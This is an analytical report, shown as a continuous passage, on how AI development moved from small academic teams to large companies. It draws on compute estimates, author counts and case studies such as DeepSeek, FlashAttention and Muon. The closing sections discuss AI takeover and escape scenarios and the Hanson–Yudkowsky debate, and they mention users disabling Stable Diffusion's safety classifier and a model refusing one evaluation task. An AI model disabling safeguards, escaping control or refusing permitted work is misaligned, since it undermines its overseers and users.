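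AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. In a 2020 contest with 146 entries, its typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. Jumper, Evans and colleagues report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that they trained the model on 128 TPU cores (64 chips) for about a week and then refined it for four days, which comes to about 700 chip-days. They trained five versions, plus an earlier model to produce extra training data, but the total was probably lower than Stable Diffusion's.

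A well-funded university with access to a cluster could have provided the hardware for AlphaFold 2. Most of the data were public too, including about 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, often spending months or years on each. DeepMind's advantage seems to have been the number of skilled people it could keep on one problem. When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time, they found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. Computer vision researchers could copy AlexNet's main idea and beat its results within a year, but AlphaFold 2 had no single idea like that for a rival to find by chance.

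Both DeepMind projects also borrowed from small teams. AlphaGo used convolutional networks with the same kind of units as AlexNet, and its paper cites AlexNet as a reason for trying them. AlphaFold 2 used forms of attention, a choice its paper traces to the Transformer's success. Each time, a few people found a method that worked on one problem, and a company with more staff and chips applied it to a much harder one.

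## Who builds the leading systems now

Companies now build almost all of the leading AI systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together 5, universities alone 1, and other organizations 2. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) accounted for 42 of the 95.

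Universities were more prominent when Krizhevsky began training networks. The first six entries in Epoch AI's table of models published since 2010 all came from universities, including Toronto. Earlier editions of the AI Index date the change to about 2014, after which companies released most of the significant models. Those editions counted 3 purely academic models for 2022 and 15 for 2023. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) notes that there were none for 2024. Epoch AI keeps adding old models to the database behind these counts, so small differences between years mean little, but the long-term shift from universities to companies is clear.

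### What counts as notable

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it beats the previous best result on a recognized benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, is historically important or is widely used. Companies with popular products have an advantage on the wide-use criterion. The citation criterion puts recent academic papers at a disadvantage, because the 2026 index uses the database from February 12, 2026, and a paper from the previous autumn had little time to collect 1,000 citations.

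AlexNet would have qualified for the index as soon as the contest results came out. The first GAN roughly tied with older methods and had no users, so a count made in early 2015 would probably have left it out. The index is therefore a fair guide to who builds the leading systems, but it does poorly at identifying who has the ideas behind them.

Counting models also gives a lot of weight to a company that releases one every few weeks. Universities still help build leading systems, but they rarely do it alone. Four of the 20 organizations in Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 are universities, and one is a nonprofit. Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models, at least three of them with a company.

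### Fivefold growth every year

The main reason is cost. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training compute also grew about fivefold a year on average between AlexNet and Grok 4, a billionfold increase in total. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

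Better chips offset only a small part of this. According to Epoch AI (2026), chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a team with a fixed budget falls behind them by a factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, each year, and the gap is nearly 40 times wider after three years. The team can still train a better model every year because methods also improve, but the companies can use most of the same improvements.

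Epoch AI's overview still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably took more computation to train. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, based on Epoch AI's estimates. That would be twice Grok 4's total and about two billion times AlexNet's.

The hardware makes this estimate plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. They were Nvidia Blackwell chips, which do arithmetic roughly two and a half times as fast as H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of them would take about four months to do 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate is still rough, as the same series gives the first GPT 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a quarter of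 OpenAI's own number.

Anthropic may have reached the same scale with its Mythos model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP, but notes that reliable estimates for recent models are hard to find.

Many companies can afford somewhat smaller runs. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from 12 developers, all of them companies, including the French startup Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Even the smallest of these runs took about 175 times as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B.

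### From three authors to three thousand

The number of people credited has grown too, though much less steadily than compute:

| System | People credited | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| First GPT, 2018 | 4 | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | more than 250 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | more than 500 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | about 200 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
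| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | more than 3,000 | not published |

These lists are a poor measure of how many people did the core work. Google's list for Gemini 2.5 covers a whole family of models, and DeepSeek's includes people who labeled data or handled business and legal compliance. The lists also leave people out, such as those who built the chips and data centers. Some developers publish no list, as was the case with xAI's Grok 4. In *Authors per AI Research Paper*, Poleg finds that AI papers in general have more authors than they did three decades ago, but warns that author counts don't measure how much each person contributed.

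Still, the core teams could be small only if the lists greatly overstated their size. If ten people did the core work on Gemini 2.5, at least 299 of every 300 people listed were peripheral. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 are more informative because they are divided by task, and the pretraining section alone names dozens of people. The work included keeping thousands of chips running together, preparing the data and watching the run for faults. Krizhevsky could handle most of these tasks alone with two graphics cards in one computer.

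### What a university can train

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a project. The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. The best-equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, partly because renting is expensive. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

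The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, and most respondents were doctoral students, so the percentages are rough. Access to computing hardware also varied a lot. One respondent's college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming cards, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100-class chips.

Four GPUs is a lot by the standards of the earlier cases. Four A100s running at 40% of their peak speed do about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, enough to repeat the final training runs of AlexNet, the Transformer and the first GPT with more than half the week left over. Training the ImageNet model from the latent diffusion paper on the same GPUs would take a little over three weeks. Stable Diffusion would take three years, and Grok 4 would take about 32,000 years.

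Khandelwal and colleagues also found that careful programming can greatly shorten training. They measured how fast different GPUs could train Pythia-1B, one of EleutherAI's research models, and extrapolated to the full run. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings, but only 18 with the best combination of memory-saving and speed-up techniques. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the optimized run would take less than half as many GPU-days. But a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-J, would still need 170 days on four A100s.

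Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, 615,000. These totals include chips used to answer customers' questions, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. The smallest of the five companies' totals is still about 60 times the computing power of the shared Swiss system.

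Governments have tried to narrow the gap. Allen and Taufer report that a US pilot program for sharing AI computing supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. They also report that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run the program's permanent successor. By comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Programs like this can help many people do research, but they are far too small to let a university train a leading system.

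Small teams still do AI research. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about large general-purpose models. The median paper had five authors, close to the size of the teams behind AlexNet and the first GPT, and used four GPUs. The GPU figure is uncertain because only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, 46% of authors whose answers could be compared with their papers said they had used more than the paper reported.

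The kind of work these teams do has changed. Only 13% of the papers were about pretraining. Most of the others adapted existing models or studied how to run them, most often using Meta's Llama family. In 2012 a team of five with four GPUs could train one of the largest networks in its field, but a team of that size now usually starts from a model that a company trained.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging and checking research instead. The numbers support their claim about competition for finished general-purpose systems, but their recommendation follows less easily because checking also takes hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, whose success researchers first credited to its training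 objective. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective had been given too much credit.

### DeepSeek and other apparent exceptions

The best-known challenge to this pattern came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek said in its technical report that training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. A month later it released R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

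V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which kept the cost down. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the standard rule gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which was almost two years older. Grok 3, released two months after V3, took about 140 times as much compute as V3. DeepSeek's hardware for the final run was modest by the standard this report applies to the earlier cases.

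DeepSeek's V3 report credits about 200 people, so the team was not small. The company's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100 GPUs before DeepSeek existed. According to the report, the $5.6 million cost of the final training run excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek is good evidence that a skilled company can get close to the leaders with much less computing. It provides very little evidence about what ten people could do, since even the final run cost about nine times the $600,000 that Stability AI's founder quoted for Stable Diffusion.

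The strongest candidate among nonprofits is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which publishes its models' weights, training data and code. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It credits careful selection of training data alone, but Ai2 also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favors the attempts that succeed. Version 3.1 mainly added about three more weeks of this training on 224 GPUs.

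Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter model on nearly 6 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one five-hundredth of Grok 4's total. Like DeepSeek, Ai2 did a lot with relatively little computing. But dozens of people worked on the OLMo 3 family, and 10²⁴ FLOP is still more than three times what GPT-3's training took. Matching a leading model on several tests is also much easier than leading overall.

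In December 2025 Poetiq, a startup of about six people founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, took first place on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It scored 54%, compared with 45% for Google's own best entry. Poetiq wrote a program that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose, test and revise solutions, and did not train a large model itself. The team needed very little hardware of its own, but it depended completely on a system that a much larger group had built, and Google could have cut off its access.

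### Who has led since 2022

No model trained by a team of ten or fewer appears to have led a major general benchmark since 2022. The leaders have come from a few large developers, mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In late 2026, a few developers held the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, lists the previous top three as GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

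This evidence could miss an exception for two reasons. A company's core team might be smaller than its credits suggest, though the GPT-4 list makes that unlikely for the largest models. These rankings also cover only general models available for testing, so they would miss a private system or one built for a single narrow purpose. A narrow system can need far less computing power than a general one, and some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as designing a pathogen, are narrow.

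## Who invents the methods now, and who gains from them

Small teams still invent many of the methods behind the leading systems, though they no longer train those systems. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced 36 techniques in two open-weight language models back to the papers that introduced them. About half of those papers used no more compute than training GPT-2 did. The largest developers probably gain more from new methods than small teams do, because the most valuable methods seem to save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs.

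### What 36 techniques cost to develop

Barnett listed techniques used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on, rather than the most cited ones. The developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had published detailed accounts of their training. For each technique, Barnett added up the estimated compute for every model trained in the original paper. The survey also records the combined speed of the chips, since some techniques need many chips for only a short time.

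| Technique | What it does | Authors | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits rare words into pieces | 3 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| AdamW, 2017 | Sets the size of weight adjustments | 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps a layer's numbers in a steady range | 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| SwiGLU, 2020 | Replaces the Transformer's ReLUs | 1 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 |
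| PTD-P, 2021 | Splits a training run across many chips | 12 | Almost none | 485 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up attention | 5 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Balance model size against training text | 22 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not given |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 5 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not given |

Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no compute. Most of these, like PTD-P, change how chips share the work but not the result, so the researchers only had to time a few training steps, though they still needed the chips.

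Barnett calculates that limiting compute to GPT-2's level would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. But many techniques fall within only one of these limits. Of the 36 techniques on the full list, 21 took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about six and a half weeks on four A100s. Hardware figures exist for only 23, and 13 of those fit within eight H100s. Only 12 techniques clearly meet both limits. All 12 papers had between one and eight authors, so small teams with modest hardware produced at least a third of the list.

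The compute used to develop a new technique has grown about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding techniques that took almost none. Of the 22 techniques from before 2023, 17 took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but only 4 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024 did. Part of that drop comes from DeepSeek citing its own work, which accounts for five of the later techniques; without them, the count is 4 of 9. Important methods developed with little compute do seem to have become rarer, though much less so than leading systems trained with little compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for new techniques.

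Teams have not grown nearly that fast. Five people introduced multi-token prediction, and their experiments took more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-3. Few groups outside a large company could pay for that work. If the growth in compute continues to 2028, Barnett expects developing a typical new technique to take about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Ai2 used to pretrain its 32-billion-parameter model.

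These totals cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique. They leave out failed attempts and the later large-scale tests that companies use to decide whether to adopt an idea. Those tests can use more compute than the original research. Fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to develop, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check it. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have managed with less. The survey also excludes methods for refining a model after its main training, which Barnett expects to take less compute to develop.

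### FlashAttention

Tri Dao and four colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published FlashAttention in May 2022. One of them, Stefano Ermon, had worked on an early diffusion model. They used hardware about as fast as eight A100s.

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its arithmetic units. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other and writes the whole table of scores to main memory. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each attention calculation produces 64 million scores, and moving them between the two memories can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the text in blocks that fit in the fast memory and never stores the whole table.

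Softmax can't give any word its final weight until it has a total over all the words. FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects it whenever a higher score turns up. In the earlier example, "muddy river bank," the scaled scores were 1, 3 and 2. If the program takes one word at a time, then after "muddy" it has a total weight of 1 and a weighted sum of (2, 0). "River" scores 2 higher, so the program multiplies both by e⁻², or 0.135, and adds the value for "river" with a weight of 1. The total is now 1.135 and the sum (10.27, 0). "Bank" scores 1 lower than "river," so it gets a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.368, which brings the total to 1.503 and the sum to (11.74, 1.47). Dividing the sum by the total gives (7.8, 1.0), as before.

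Because the method gives the same answer as the standard one, the team could show it was safe to use without a huge training run. Meta used it for Llama 3. Five months before the method was published, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had published a related way to save memory, with experiments that used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Barnett's list includes both methods.

### Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns the error signal for each weight into an adjustment. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and five colleagues (2024) introduced one that developers have since used to train some of the largest open-weight models.

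The error signal for a layer is a table of numbers, and it often pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon evens these out. It scales the table down and then puts it five times through a calculation that changes the strength s of each direction to:

3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A direction that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.68, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.71, so a ninefold difference nearly disappears. The calculation needs only matrix multiplication and addition, which suits GPUs. Jordan and colleagues estimate that a network learns over 30% more from a given amount of data.

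They tested Muon in public contests to train small networks as fast as possible. It cut the record for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on one A100, and improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. According to a copy of the GPT-2 contest's documentation on Trendshift, a later run took 3 minutes on eight H100s, compared with 45 minutes for an earlier reproduction of the model. At $2 per chip-hour, that later run costs about 80 cents. Muon accounts for only part of the gain, because contributors also changed the network's design.

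Tests this cheap let almost anyone take part, but they cannot show that a method works in a model thousands of times larger. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, showed this for Muon. PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks, now offers both Jordan's version of Muon and Moonshot's, which rescales the adjustments so that developers can keep the settings they had tuned for AdamW. NVIDIA reports that developers used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the best open models. It also notes that related optimizers have existed for at least a decade.

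Muon is a very clear example of a small group improving large models after 2022. A small group may well have developed a similar method in 2026, but outsiders usually learn that a method matters only when a large developer reports using it, which can take a year or two.

### Why larger developers gain more

How much compute a method saves can depend on the size of the training run. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where these savings came from.

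Researchers took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most had cut compute by less than a factor of two. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the same easy target, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding rough figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to 76, still far short of 22,000.

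The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the gap widened. At a harder target, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. In both designs, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks as a power of the compute C:

Transformer error ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM error ∝ C^(−0.067)

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, grows as C^0.39, so it is 2.4 times as large with ten times the compute and about 15 times as large with a thousand times the compute. If switching to Transformers cuts a university's compute needs tenfold, the same public method cuts the needs of a company with a thousand times the compute nearly 150-fold.

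The Chinchilla scaling laws are another gain of this kind. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow together. Following the old advice wastes little compute in a small run but a lot in a large one. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for by 2023 to this correction and the switch to Transformers.

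| Estimate | Scale of training | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues | Published models of many sizes | 22,000 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 76 | About 1.5 |

The top figure may be too high even for large runs. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that newer methods and bigger budgets tend to arrive together, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold. At the small scale in the bottom row, methods have improved at a rate much closer to hardware's.

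Small teams might also discard an idea that a company would keep, because a method that works well only at scale looks unimpressive when tested on four GPUs. The Chinchilla study used about a third of GPT-3's training compute, more than any university group was likely to have.

How far to trust all this depends on the number. The rise from 7.9 to 29 is a measurement, and a 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did. The total of 3,360 is much shakier. The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings could narrow the gap. (The final experiments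 took three days on eight V100s, so this is itself a small team's work on modest hardware.)

Not every method favors large developers. The improvements to the Transformer since 2017 that the team tested together saved about the same share of compute at every size, and so did AdamW compared with an older optimizer. The study did not test Muon, but if Muon behaves like AdamW, a student and a large company would save about the same percentage, though the company would save far more compute in total.

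### Are small teams more original?

Many people believe that small teams have the more original ideas, partly because of a 2019 paper in *Nature* by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. It reported that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop what already exists. It used the disruption index, which looks at the later papers that cite a given paper or the works in its reference list:

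D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, researchers stop citing them, and D approaches 1.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result comes largely from the length of reference lists. In an invented example, a paper lists five references and 20 later papers cite it. Of these, 12 cite none of the references and 8 cite at least one. Another 20 papers cite the references but not the paper, so D is (12 − 8) / 40, or 0.1. If the same paper had listed 30 references, perhaps 15 of the 20 would have cited at least one, and perhaps 180 other papers would have cited the references but not the paper. D would then be (5 − 15) / 200, or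 −0.05, for the same research. Larger teams list more references, so they score lower.

When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as single authors' lists, the index rose with team size instead of falling. They also built a version that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, this average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new version is also better at identifying work that experts admire. It ranks a computer science paper with a Test of Time award, the kind the GAN paper won, above an ordinary paper 94% of the time, compared with 55% for the original index.

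This result seriously weakens the general claim, but it is weaker evidence about AlexNet or the Transformer than it might seem. The difference is modest, the data cover all of science, and Huang and Xie do not claim that adding people makes a project more disruptive. The GAN and Transformer papers had eight authors each, so their teams are among the larger ones by this study's scale.

For AI in particular, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Papers by company teams scored 42% higher on disruption than papers by university teams. University papers were more novel, meaning they cited unusual combinations of earlier work. By 2022, company teams were producing 25 state-of-the-art models a year, compared with 2 from universities. The objection about reference lists may also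 apply to the 42% figure, and the papers all predate ChatGPT.

A study of 143,000 AI researchers found that those who moved from universities to companies did less disruptive work afterward. It is one of 105 studies of disruption over time listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Both this finding and the earlier one can be true, because companies may hire people whose work is already unusually influential. Company papers would then look better on average even though each person's work becomes more conventional after the move.

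Most of the 105 studies in the inventory report that innovation in general has become less disruptive. One found that AI research was an exception after 2014, while another found that AI patents had become less disruptive. Three of the five people who compiled the inventory also wrote the best-known paper reporting the general decline, so the inventory is not a neutral source, but it includes studies with contrary findings.

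A simpler explanation for any shortage of landmark methods from universities is that researchers have left for industry. New researchers may be just as inventive as Alex Krizhevsky was, but they now probably work for companies. According to figures in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), 41% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2011 and 71% in 2022, while the share who stayed in academia fell from 42% to 20%.

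### Methods nobody publishes

All of these counts depend on what people publish. Barnett could trace the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers described them. The companies with the most capable systems disclose much less, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the methods in those systems came from small teams or from outside the company. Barnett warns that innovations from closed laboratories may need different amounts of compute, and these companies often work at the largest scale. If their methods take more compute to develop, the finding that half of the methods took little compute overstates what small teams can do.

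Secrecy can also hide small teams. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, is the only author of the SwiGLU paper. If Google had kept it private, outsiders would have seen one person's useful method as part of a large company's system, or not known about it at all.

Whatever the true share is, the exchange favors the companies. They can read every outside paper and combine it with their own unpublished methods, while a small team has only the public ones. A company could be using Muon today without anyone outside knowing.

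### AI systems that choose the experiments

AI systems have begun to do part of this work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on how well they choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended AI research problem, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The model can use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At 40% of peak speed, that is more than enough to train every model in the Transformer paper.

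Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each task was the baseline. The score is the expert's compute divided by the model's, so a model that needs 10 hours of GPU time to reach a result that took the expert 20 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the GPU, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

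This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The latest models are better mainly at getting to a good answer quickly.

The models have not yet invented a method on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the submissions by originality, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. None of the 540 contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either. A forty-hour task with a clear score may simply reward careful tuning, and Goodfellow's argument in a bar would have been hard to turn into such a task.

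In some ways, the tasks make the models look better than they would in real research. Each task comes with a quick, reliable measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this measure on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and rarely repeated an experiment to check. Nor did they have to decide which problems were worth working on. Models did less well in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested something closer to that by showing them pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

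For a small team, the price may matter more than the score. One expert attempt costs as much as 32 attempts by Opus 5.5, and two people with a rented GPU can now get help that once required a laboratory. EleutherAI was short of people as well as chips, and a similar group today would be less held back by a lack of people.

A small team would not catch up with the large companies by using these models, because the large companies can use them too. If everyone gets 2.3 times as much out of each chip, a company with a thousand times as many chips keeps the same lead. It can also pay for more thinking. Making an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments cost 53% more and seemed to raise its efficiency by 38%, although the result is also consistent with no gain. Small teams benefit most where a shortage of labor held them back, and only on work that the model's developer allows;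 Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks.

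## What the record implies about where dangerous systems could originate

Writers on AI risk use "dangerous system" in two main senses. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, mean a model that can, for example, automate cyberattacks, help design a biological weapon or permanently escape human control. Others mean artificial superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks." Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote that paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think such a system could plausibly cause human extinction.

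A small group's model only has to reach a certain level of skill to help someone make a pathogen, and it may be just as harmful even if a company somewhere has a better one. To overpower everybody, the model would probably have to be ahead of whatever others could use against it.

### Three routes

A small group could invent and train a dangerous system itself, invent a method that a large developer then uses to build one, or copy or alter something a large developer has already made.

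AlexNet is the best evidence that a small group could do everything itself, since three people with two gaming cards built an image classifier that remained the best in the field until the following year. But it could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The first GPT was closer to a general system, but its four developers were OpenAI employees building on other people's methods, and they had to fine-tune the model separately for each task. None of the five cases shows a small group, on its own, building the most capable general system of its time. This is weaker evidence that small groups couldn't do so than it seems, because hardly anyone was trying to build general systems before about 2018.

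In many more cases, a larger developer adopted a small team's method. DeepMind and Nvidia generated far better images with GANs than Goodfellow had, OpenAI built GPT-3 on the Transformer, and Stability AI paid to scale up latent diffusion. Moonshot AI did the same for Muon after 2022. If a dangerous system arose this way, it would belong to a company that regulators already know about. The method's inventors would have no say in how the company used it, and might not know that the company was using it.

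Copying has the clearest record of harm. People switched off Stable Diffusion's safety classifier and trained the model further to make pictures its license prohibited. EleutherAI rebuilt GPT-3 in part from a published description, and Katherine Crowson needed only six days to combine two OpenAI releases into a system that could do what neither could alone. Theft is also a form of copying, although none of the five cases involved it. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of highly capable models.

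### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small projects

In late 2008, before AlexNet existed, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, debated whether a small project could take over the world. MIRI later published their long series of blog posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

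Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, his team should have outpaced everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community."

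Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's case lacked a strong enough feedback loop. He cares most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, but a program that made itself more intelligent would also be better at finding the next improvement. His precedent is the human brain, which let one species overtake all the others. In a passage quoted by a reader of Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano cites the 2011 debate for Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group, not a large industry.

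That debate took place before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The question was whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the vote went from 45–40 for Yudkowsky to 33–32 for himself. He adds that the shift probably means little, since people arguing a contrarian view usually gain votes.

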